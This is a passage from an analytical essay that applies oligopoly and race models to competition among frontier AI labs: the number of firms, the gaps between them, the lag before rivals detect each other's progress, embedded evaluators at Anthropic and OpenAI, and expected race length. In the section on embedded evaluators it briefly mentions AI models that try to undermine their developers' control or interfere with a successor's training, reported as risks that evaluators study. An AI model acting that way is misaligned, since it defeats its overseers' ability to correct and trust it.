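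The rival would still finish three months later if nothing stopped it. So the lead is decisive only if the winner can use those three months to gain a lasting advantage, such as by tying up customers and chip supplies or, in the most extreme versions of the argument, disabling its competitors. The winner also has to keep its methods from leaking. Tan simply assumes that the first AI of this kind would dominate in every field and leave the follower with almost nothing.

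That assumption is much stronger than Gan's. With *κ* at 0.075, a three-month lead raises a laboratory's odds against a single rival by only 25%. *κ* would have to be about 13 times as high for the same lead to give it a 95% chance of winning. Nothing in the market data so far suggests that a lead matters that much. OpenAI started selling AI long before Anthropic but still lost first place. The data can't rule out such a large effect, though, because no firm has yet reached the stage at which the feedback is supposed to take over.

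Firms choose their speed based on the prize they expect, so their expectations may matter more than what has happened so far. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an amended version adds that coming models may soon reach the company's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, although no existing model has. A prospectus has to list risks and is meant to attract investors, so it isn't a neutral forecast. But if several leading firms believe they will lose without recursive self-improvement, each has reason to race for a decisive lead now, even while its customers remain free to leave.

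## How the number of firms and the gap between them matter

A merger or bankruptcy among frontier firms changes the number of firms racing and usually the gap between those that remain. In oligopoly theory, fewer firms can sustain restraint more easily. Two price-setting firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50, while five need at least 0.80. But two giants might race harder than five ordinary firms. Two recent models are a fair test of this possibility because the firms in them don't coordinate at all.

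### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster for everyone. If more firms share the same total resources, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

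A simplified example, which ignores the timing of the discovery, shows why. Suppose each firm spends a share *s* of its resources on speed, and its chance of winning equals its share of all firms' spending on speed. The winner's AI is safe with probability 0.85(1 − *s*). If the AI is safe, the winner gains 100. If it is unsafe, every firm loses 300. With *n* equal firms, each spends a share (*n* − 1)/(5*n* − 1) on speed.

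| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Value of winning | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 24% | 2 | −73 |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | −9 | −81 |
| 5 | 17% | 29% | −17 | −88 |

A firm's own carelessness matters only if its AI comes first. More rivals make that less likely, so the firm risks less by neglecting safety.

The fourth column turns negative between two firms and three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this point the critical market size. Beyond it, a firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it races because losing would be worse. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is similar to the "suicide region" in Tan's model, but that region can arise with only two players and a fixed risk, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and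 colleagues' model the risk rises with the number of firms.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI is disastrous when the number of firms is below the critical market size, and raises it when the number is above. A likely reason is that firms that expect AGI to be valuable spend part of the extra money on protecting that value. When AGI has negative expected value, firms benefit from delay, but better-funded rivals shorten the delay, so each firm has more reason to hurry.

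Limiting firms' computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work both quickly and safely. However, UChicago Harris reports that a cautious public project could make private firms more careful, even though it would add a competitor.

### From five laboratories to two

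Gan's model, in which laboratories compete for a prize on top of their ordinary business, gives numbers for each step. The hurdle is again the smallest cut in cumulative hazard for which a laboratory will accept a month's delay.

| Laboratories | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on research | Length of the transition, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
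| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Reducing the number of laboratories from five to four does not change the risk, because in both cases they all do as much research as they can. A reduction from three to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, because each laboratory then takes account of half the danger it creates instead of a third, and has only one rival to win the prize from.

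These figures are based on the assumption that, at a given pace, an industry is equally dangerous however many laboratories it has. Gan also tries assuming that each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. The part of the hurdle due to the contest is then 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)*π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* is the steepness of the contest and *π* is the prize's share of industry value.

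Adding laboratories has two opposing effects in this formula. The chance that a rival would otherwise win, 1 − 1/*N*, rises from 50% with two laboratories to 80% with five, so each laboratory has more to gain by speeding up. But each is also less likely to win, so the prize's share of its expected earnings falls from 60% to 38%. The contest part is 6.8% a month for two laboratories, peaks at 7.5% for three, and falls back to 6.8% for five.

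In this version, each laboratory would work at the same pace whether there were two or five, so five would create two and a half times as much danger in total as two. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added laboratory, from one to five.

A small field also makes rivals more likely to slow down when one laboratory slows down a little. In the main version of the model, they do so if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a laboratory's ordinary business, where *N* is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. With four, it has to be worth more than eight times that business, and with five, more than fifteen times.

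Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, adds the familiar point that a small group can deter cheating, but argues that even two laboratories would still have to negotiate each deal and check that the other was keeping to it. Some cooperation would also make matters worse, because laboratories that pooled chips and data would reach deployment sooner and have less time for safety research.

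### The case that concentration makes the race worse

Having fewer firms is safer in both models, even if the firms neither trust nor threaten each other. Anyone who thinks concentration is dangerous therefore has to argue that something else changes when there are fewer firms.

In the main version of Gan's model, a larger prize can't make two laboratories race as hard as three. A winner with fewer competitors might earn more, but however large the prize, two laboratories' hurdle can't exceed 8.0% a month, which is below the 8.3% for three. A steeper contest, in which a one-year lead multiplied a laboratory's odds by 4.7 instead of 2.5, would make two laboratories race as hard as three do now.

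When each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, a larger prize has more effect. If the prize grew from three businesses to four, two laboratories would race as hard as three. But with fewer sources of danger, the chance of catastrophe would be 60% instead of 75%. Even if both laboratories did as much research as possible, the chance would still be only 67%.

Larger firms may also be able to go faster. Suppose two laboratories took over the computing power of five and each still spent half its share on research. By Gan's formula, the transition would take 13 months instead of 18. The laboratories in Gan's model wouldn't choose to speed up, because extra chips give them no new reason to hurry. They would keep the old pace and spend a smaller share of their computing power on research. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra resources bring AGI sooner.

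The most serious argument against reducing the number of firms is that it can narrow the gap between them. Suppose a leader is a year ahead of two followers, who then merge, pool their chips and staff, and catch up. There are now two firms instead of three, but they are level, which is when firms push hardest in many models of races. If the danger comes from the most advanced AI model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, losing a follower does not reduce it.

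Two rivals are also enough for the worst outcome in Tan's model. Kapelko's condition for a suicide region is that the expected loss from disaster must exceed the cost of deployment times *S*/(1 − 2*S*), where *S* is the follower's share of the prize. The number of players doesn't appear in this inequality. If the follower gets nothing, any expected loss above zero meets the condition.

In this case, two evenly matched firms, each with half the industry's chips, compete for a prize that the loser doesn't share. That race could well be more dangerous than one among five unequal firms. But the argument depends on which firms combine. If the leader in the example bought one of its followers, the field would also shrink to two, but the gap would stay open or widen. If a distant laggard went bankrupt, the leaders would be no closer together.

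### What a lead does to the firms on either side of it

A firm that is ahead can give up some of its lead, an option that a firm level with its rival doesn't have. A lead also changes how much each firm gains by hurrying.

In Gan's contest formula for two laboratories, a gap between them gives the leader less reason to hurry and the follower slightly more. When they are level, gaining a month adds 2.25% to either laboratory's expected value. When one is a year ahead, gaining another month adds 1.5% for the leader and 2.5% for the follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise reports that people in an experimental version of the race chose the unsafe option less often when ahead and more often when behind.

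Theories differ on whether a leader would slow down when its lead allows it. In many patent-race models, a long lead discourages the follower, and the leader relaxes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower never gives up, and the leader waits for the follower only if the gap is small.

Whether a firm can afford to give up some of its lead depends on how it earns money. If all the profit comes from finishing first, a firm with a lead can safely give up some of it. If customers pay more each month for the better model, a smaller lead costs the firm money straight away. Today's AI market works mostly in the second way, so a large commercial lead may not make a company as patient as it would be in patent-race models.

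### How far apart the developers are

The two leading American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, are one point apart on the index described earlier, and Google is some distance behind. Leads can also be very short. In the research group Epoch AI's list of frontier models, Google took first place on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI took it back 16 days later.

Chinese developers are further behind, though by how much depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could reach nine months, for reasons including export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model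 on the outputs of a better one.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, gives a much smaller figure, a performance gap of about 3%. This is hard to compare with the other figures because a few per cent on a test can represent months of work. For example, the best models with openly available weights trailed closed ones by eight points on Epoch AI's index in early 2026. Eight points is only about 5% of a leading model's score, but Epoch AI equates the gap with a lag of four months. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months.

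Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, looks much closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself selected, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also tied with Sol in a public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But government testers found it well below the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The cyber result is probably a better guide to danger than a chatbot ranking.

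American firms that agreed among themselves to slow down would also have to account for outsiders such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI (2026) assessed that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

### How a follower outside the group limits restraint

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much room such outsiders leave. In the model, the leading country's laboratories follow a common rule, while a follower six months behind races throughout. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

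If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and slows down. With steady research speeds, it needs ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months to catch up, where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to original research when the leader stops. A follower that was getting 80% of its progress from copying when the leader stopped would need 12 months to close a six-month gap and 18 months to close a nine-month gap. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would close the six-month gap in six months.

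The leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays in front for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower can on its own research, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed. Doubling speed takes four times as much computing power in this model, so the leader needs less than 1% of its computing power to do this, though staying in front isn't the same as being safe.

| Leader's pace | Does the leader stay in front? | Chance of catastrophe from either country |
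|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Yes | 80% |
| 2.5% of computing power on research | Yes | 57% |
| 0.85% on research | Yes, barely | 72% |
| 0.06% on research | No, overtaken after about 14 months | Not given |

The last row shows the pace the laboratories would choose together if there were no follower, at which the risk would then be only 6%. With the follower racing, the best steady pace leaves a risk of 57%, more than half of which comes from the follower. A slower pace raises the total risk because the follower has more time to build dangerous systems. Spending more on safety reduces the risk, to 41% when 5% of computing power goes to research and 25% to safety.

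These figures depend on the assumptions that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed and that its systems are dangerous even while they are second best. If only the most advanced AI in the world were dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower would add no risk until it caught up, and the leading group could hold back for longer.

The timing of a slowdown matters too. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. If nobody else is racing, the rule lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but if the follower is racing, it raises the total danger from 80% to 97%. The rule takes effect mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

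Slowing the outsider would let the group pause for longer. If copying were half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk after the longest possible pause would fall from 29% to 18%. If the follower's own research were a quarter slower, the leader could pause for 13.5 months, and the risk would fall to 24%. Better security against theft and distillation would slow copying, and chip controls would slow the follower's own research.

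American firms would therefore need to know more than the size of the lag before slowing down. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, because its computing power would keep growing while the leader made no progress.

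## What rivals can see of each other's progress

American firms that slowed down together would have to watch each other as well as the Chinese developers behind them. In most of the models discussed so far, a firm sees a rival speed up immediately or one round later. Real firms do most of their work in private, so a firm may not learn that a rival has sped up until the rival starts selling a better AI system.

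### Secret price cuts

George Stigler made the detection of secret price cuts central to oligopoly theory in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). If a cartel member cuts its price openly, its rivals are likely to respond immediately, so it has reason to offer secret discounts to a few large customers. Its rivals see only their own sales and have to judge whether they are losing more customers than chance would explain. Stigler argued that collusion works best where prices become public, as when a government opens sealed bids and announces each bidder's offer.

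Restraint is harder to sustain when firms are slow to notice that a rival has cheated. Suppose three price-setting firms equally split a monopoly profit of 1 per round. A firm that undercuts the others earns 1 per round instead of 1/3 until they notice, and nothing afterwards. If they notice after *k* rounds, cheating is worth (1 − *δ*^*k*)/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the discount factor, and restraint is worth 1/(3(1 − *δ*)). Restraint is an equilibrium only if *δ* is at least (2/3)^(1/*k*). For *n* firms, 1 − 1/*n* replaces 2/3.

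| Rounds before rivals notice | Critical discount factor, 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Slow detection undermines restraint most in large groups. With a discount factor of 0.9, up to ten firms can sustain restraint if they catch a cheat after one round. The limit falls to five firms if detection takes two rounds, and to two firms if it takes four rounds.

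### False alarms

A firm may also react to a breach that never happened. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled firms that choose how much to produce and can see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak. The firms treat any price below a certain level as a breach, compete hard for a fixed number of rounds, and then return to restraint. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms know that weak demand is to blame, but they have to fight anyway because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

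The game between A and B from the opening section shows how much false alarms can reduce the value of restraint. Each firm earns 50 a year when both hold back and 40 when both race, and a firm that races alone earns 64. Suppose a real breach has a 90% chance of being detected, each year of restraint has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the discount factor is 0.9. Retaliation must then last at least three years to deter cheating. With three years of retaliation, restraint is worth 480 to each firm in present value, compared with 500 if there were no false alarms. Permanent retaliation would also deter cheating, but restraint would be worth only 453 because the first false alarm would end it for good.

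With worse information, such as a 30% chance of a false alarm and only a 60% chance of detecting a real breach, no length of retaliation is enough to sustain restraint.

Even in the good case, A and B would race for about three years in every 13, although neither ever cheated. Retaliating by racing may also increase the danger for everyone, so frontier firms have a strong reason to check a suspicion before acting on it and to keep any retaliation short.

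### How long a breach can stay hidden

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which firms can hide their progress. A new AI model stays inside the company for a fixed time *L*, the detection lag, before it earns money, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival. If one firm starts racing while its rival paces at speed *g*, the racing firm builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can react. The rival then races too, but never catches up.

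Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard is between the two cutoffs described earlier, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a maximum, *L*\*. The earlier example, in which *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, shows where the maximum comes from. Here the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant *h*, and each firm's value is per unit of initial profit, starting from when the first hidden progress reaches the market.

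- Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4.
- While its breach is secret, a racing firm's profit grows at a rate of 1.5, so racing that the rival never noticed would be worth 1/(1.5 + *h*).
- When both firms race, profit grows at a rate of only 1, so joint racing is worth 1/(2 + *h*).

A breach that the rival discovers after time *L* has a value between the last two. That value equals 0.4 at *L*\* = −ln[0.8(1 − *h*)(2 + *h*)]/(1.5 + *h*).

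| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of racing that the rival never notices | Longest lag, *L*\* | Longest lag if one unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 10.5 months |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | 0.400 or less | No limit | No limit |

Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms prefer to race regardless of what they can see of each other's progress. At 0.5, joint racing is worth as much as pacing, so a firm gains by cheating if it gets any head start. At 0.9, a firm that raced in secret forever would gain only 4% over pacing, and it would need more than six years of secrecy to gain anything. At 1.0 and above, a firm doesn't gain by cheating even if its rival never finds out.

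On the ten-year scale, a lag of six months would rule out pacing only if the hazard were between 5% and about 5.6% a year. But that scale assumes that joint racing raises profits by 10% a year, and the leading firms' revenues have been growing far faster. If everything in the example happened five times as fast, including the danger and the discounting, the three limits would shrink to about 2, 8 and 15 months. Pacing can survive a longer lag when firms are more patient, because a patient firm cares more about the long race that follows discovery. On the ten-year scale, lowering the discount rate from 30% to 20% a year raises the limit at a hazard of 0.6 from 10.5 to 17 months.

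The weakest assumption in this analysis is that a hidden model does nothing until its release. A laboratory can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which makes a secret head start more valuable and shortens the longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing. An unreleased model can also cause a disaster, which has the opposite effect because a firm that cheats takes on that risk before it earns anything. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag for two firms that start level.

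### When restraint is hard to see

A lag can also hide a rival's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground while its rival keeps going, and the danger continues. A firm that has heard nothing can't be sure whether its rival has already stopped.

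In one example, taking the unit of time as a year, the hazard is a constant 1 per year. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's, and the discount rate is 0.1. If both firms stop immediately, each gets 10 times its current profit. If both race forever, each gets about 1.2 times its current profit. Endless racing is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years on average, and even then there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

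At that very slow rate, news takes 15 years on average to arrive. The rival has only about one chance in 16 of hearing about the stop before disaster strikes, but racing is so bad that a firm is still just willing to take that chance. When news travels faster, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so both wait and go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

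Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the type that never stops. If trust is low enough, neither firm stops in any equilibrium. At intermediate trust, two rational firms can stop together at a date they both expect, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. At high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

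Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop, unless the news is very fast. A firm that is supposed to stop at the expected date could instead keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped. If news is slow, waiting for proof means a long period of extra danger, so the firm stops on the expected date and trusts its rival to do the same. If news is faster, waiting adds less danger, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first only when news is very fast, because a rational rival will then follow almost at once.

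The table gives Fudenberg and Koh's example and a milder one worked out from their formulas, with a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3.

| | Their example | Milder danger, less patience |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the rival is rational | 8% | 60% |
| Stopping together is an equilibrium if news takes | More than 2.3 years | More than 2.9 years |
| Nobody ever stops if news takes | 7 months to 2.3 years | 13 months to 2.9 years |
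| A firm is willing to stop first if news takes | Less than 7 months | Less than 13 months |

More transparency does this damage only within a narrow range of trust, about 7% to 12% in their example and 57% to 70% in the milder one. Firms with more trust than that can stop however fast or slowly news travels. But executives who half trust each other could plausibly fall in the second range, where partial transparency could leave them worse off than either secrecy or prompt disclosure.

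The problem is probably less severe for AI than in the model, where firms can't restart. A real firm that paused could resume if its rival didn't follow, so it would have less to lose by pausing first.

### What rivals can observe

Model releases are the clearest signal of a firm's progress. Rivals can test a new model on the day it comes out, but they can't tell whether its developer has a stronger one in reserve. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, points out that companies could sell weaker versions of their models and keep the full capabilities for themselves.

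Benchmark scores allow quick comparisons but become less informative as models approach the maximum. If every company scores 95%, they may simply be training on the benchmark, according to a source in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

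Data centres are too big to hide, so outsiders can follow their construction from satellite images and building permits. A new building shows how much computing power a firm will have, but not how the firm will use it. A firm could speed up its research by moving chips away from serving customers, and outsiders would see no change in the building.

Firms also learn about each other through people. Researchers who change jobs know what their former employer was working on, and a wave of hiring in one speciality suggests where a company is heading. Participants in the interview study expected insiders to leak milestones, and mentioned the industry's culture of boasting about capabilities. These signals can arrive early, but they are ambiguous, like the low price in Green and Porter's model. A rumour of a breakthrough could mean that a rival has broken the tacit agreement, or it could be ordinary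 progress or marketing.

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. System cards are much more detailed than rumours, but they usually come out with the model they describe, so they do little to shorten the lag.

Firms hide their unreleased models, research methods and division of computing power from rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but calls this speculative because outsiders know so little about those systems. Regulators can see little more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that some rules cover only released models, while others exempt research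 without clearly distinguishing it from internal use.

Rivals can see roughly where a competitor stood some time ago and how much computing power it will have in future, but they mostly cannot see whether it is speeding up or slowing down now.

### How long models stay inside

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that frontier companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other improvements before releasing GPT-4.

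By the limits calculated above, six weeks is short enough for pacing at most hazards between the cutoffs, even if events move five times as fast as on the ten-year scale. In that faster case, six months is too long at the lowest of the three hazards. But internal use is only the last part of the detection lag. A firm that decides to speed up must first plan and train a model, and rivals may not notice that either. If training takes three months and internal use takes six weeks, rivals learn of the decision after four and a half months. By then the firm could be well into training its next model.

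The lag could become much longer. In the interview study, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep to themselves any models that can do AI research, and only 20% expected a public release. A firm would then release a model only when it needed the revenue, and its public models would reveal less and less about its progress. But a laboratory with large computing bills can't easily leave its best product unsold.

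Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice all now require developers to report on risks from internal use, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. These reports concern safety, and their guide recommends sending some of the most sensitive information only to regulators. The reports could help a government enforce a slowdown, but they would give rivals little warning of a change in pace.

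METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has looked more directly at firms' internal systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of the risks from internal AI agents, covers February and March 2026. Fudenberg and Koh cite it as evidence of the gap between firms' public deployments and their internal systems. But METR published it on 19 May, seven weeks after the period ended. A rival relying on it would have learned about March's internal systems no sooner than it learned about Mythos Preview. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the next exercise as covering August to October, so the series does not cover April to July.

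A second METR document shows how quickly such assessments go out of date. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger from automating its own research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the staff survey behind it was small and coarse and Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence. Both the report and the review cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither applies to Mythos Preview.

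### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider working inside a company could see its pace change as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. A firm gains from being watched because its rivals then have less reason to suspect it or to race as a precaution.

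The leading companies have begun to let such evaluators in. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. METR will publish its risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models.

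OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, which places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on what they can see. The staff are allowed to disclose those limits, so readers can at least judge what they could have missed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

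Earlier access improves on the old practice of testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise during internal use, long before release, and depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, a misaligned model could interfere with its successor's training.

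But embedded evaluators look for danger, not for the evidence about speed that rivals need to coordinate tacitly. Apollo's team will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and none of its four areas of work concerns how fast OpenAI is moving. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives information about computing power and training as an example of what is commercially sensitive. Rivals would want that information most. With embedded evaluators, somebody outside the company therefore learns of a change in pace sooner, but rivals don't yet.

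One of the three parts of METR's proposal analyses how much AI automation is speeding up a developer's progress. Companies can also release progress data themselves. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI released figures on its models' perplexity over time, which measures how well they predict text. If such figures were published promptly and included unreleased models, they would reveal a change of pace better than a benchmark score would.

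An evaluator could also confirm a promise without publishing the underlying numbers. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, outsiders could not tell whether it would have paused then anyway. An evaluator with access to its plans and computing records could tell them. A stricter rule would require closer inspection. The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government cap the level of risk for each company, and says that auditors enforcing the cap would have to identify which uses of AI were automating AI research.

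A statement like that is useful only if rivals believe it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to check developers' safety and security claims, and proposes audits based on deep access to private information. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may not achieve much if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings. A company can also end an arrangement. Removing an evaluator early would be a warning that rivals could see immediately, but letting a four-month pilot expire would be much harder to interpret.

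### Whether seeing a close rival speeds up the race

Better information about rivals could make the race less safe, as Armstrong and colleagues found for teams that choose their safety level only once. In Vickers's races, firms make the most effort when they are level, so disclosure would lead a leader to ease off if it learned that its rival was far behind, but to work harder if it learned that its rival was level.

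Much of that harm has already happened for today's top firms, because public tests show Anthropic and OpenAI almost level, and each knows it. But neither gets prompt evidence of whether the other is speeding up, and tacit restraint depends on that evidence. This mix of public and private information seems close to the worst one for restraint.

Firms can't completely separate information about their pace from information about their position, because a rival that knows where a company started and how fast it has moved can work out where it is now. Detailed figures on unreleased models could also reveal an unsuspected lead and push followers to hurry. A short statement that a company has or hasn't kept to its announced pace would reveal much less. METR is well placed to make such statements because it is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, competition law limits what rivals may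 learn about each other through a shared intermediary. The statements would also have to come quickly. In *Racing to Ruin*, a half-trusting firm can be persuaded to stop first if news arrives within a few months, but it has a reason to wait if the news takes a year or two.

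## How the expected length of the race changes incentives

Whether firms can hold back depends partly on how long they expect the race to last. News about a rival is useful only if there is still time to act on it, and a threat to retaliate deters nobody if the race will be over before anyone can carry it out.

### Unravelling from a known last round

Suppose A and B in the 20% table both know that the race will last exactly ten years. In year ten both race, because there are no later years for their choices to affect. In year nine each knows that the other will race next year whatever happens now, so holding back gains it nothing later, and both race then too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier year. A and B each earn 400 over the ten years, when they could have earned 500.

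Tacit coordination breaks down in any race that the firms know must end by a certain date, even if it could end sooner. Moving that date from ten years away to a hundred doesn't prevent this.

Uncertainty about when the race will end helps the firms hold back. If there is always some chance of another year, backward induction has no known final year to start from. As with the drastic innovations discussed earlier, the firms' effective discount factor is then their ordinary one times the chance of another round. A and B need it to be at least 0.58. If their ordinary discount factor is 0.9, they can hold back as long as the race has no more than about a 35% chance of ending each year. Restraint is therefore possible in a race that lasts three years on average, but not in one that they know will last exactly a hundred years.

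For restraint to last, the chance that the race ends in any given year also has to stay low. Suppose A and B expect that chance to be 10% a year for five years and 40% a year after that. In the later years their effective discount factor is only 0.54, so they will race. Restraint in year five therefore can't preserve any later restraint, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. Firms may start racing years before the final stretch because they expect it to be short.

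An ending that comes whatever the firms do makes restraint harder, but the risk of a disaster that only racing can cause has the opposite effect, because the firms can avoid it by holding back. The earlier calculations for A and B did not include the possibility that a disaster would end the game. If racing carries a 20% risk each year of ending both firms' profits for good, permanent joint racing is worth about 143 to each firm instead of 400, and the critical discount factor falls from 0.58 to 0.39.

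### A race that ends with a prize

The AI race may end with one firm winning a very large prize. An example with invented numbers shows how this changes firms' incentives. Three firms each earn C = 3 a round if all hold back and P = 1 if all race. A firm that races alone earns D = 5. In every round there is a probability *h* that the race ends and one firm wins a prize *V*. If all hold back or all race, each firm's chance of winning is 1/*n*, or a third. A firm that races alone has a chance *q* of one half. The ordinary discount factor *d* is 0.97, so the effective one, *δ*, is 0.97(1 − *h*). If any firm races, all three race from the next round on.

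Restraint is an equilibrium if

(D − C) + *h*(*q* − 1/*n*)*V* ≤ (C − P) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

The left side is what a firm gains, in profit and in a better chance of the prize, by racing while the others hold back. The right side is the present value of what it loses in the race that follows. With *h* at 10% and a prize of 500, the gain is 2 + 8.3 = 10.3 and the loss is 13.7, so the firm holds back. With a prize of 1,000, the gain is 18.7, so the firm races.

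| Chance that the race ends each round | Average length, rounds | Loss from retaliation | Largest prize that allows restraint | The same prize in rounds of industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 23.5 | 2,580 | 286 |
| 10% | 10 | 13.7 | 705 | 78 |
| 15% | 7 | 9.4 | 296 | 33 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 | 80 | 9 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | None | None |

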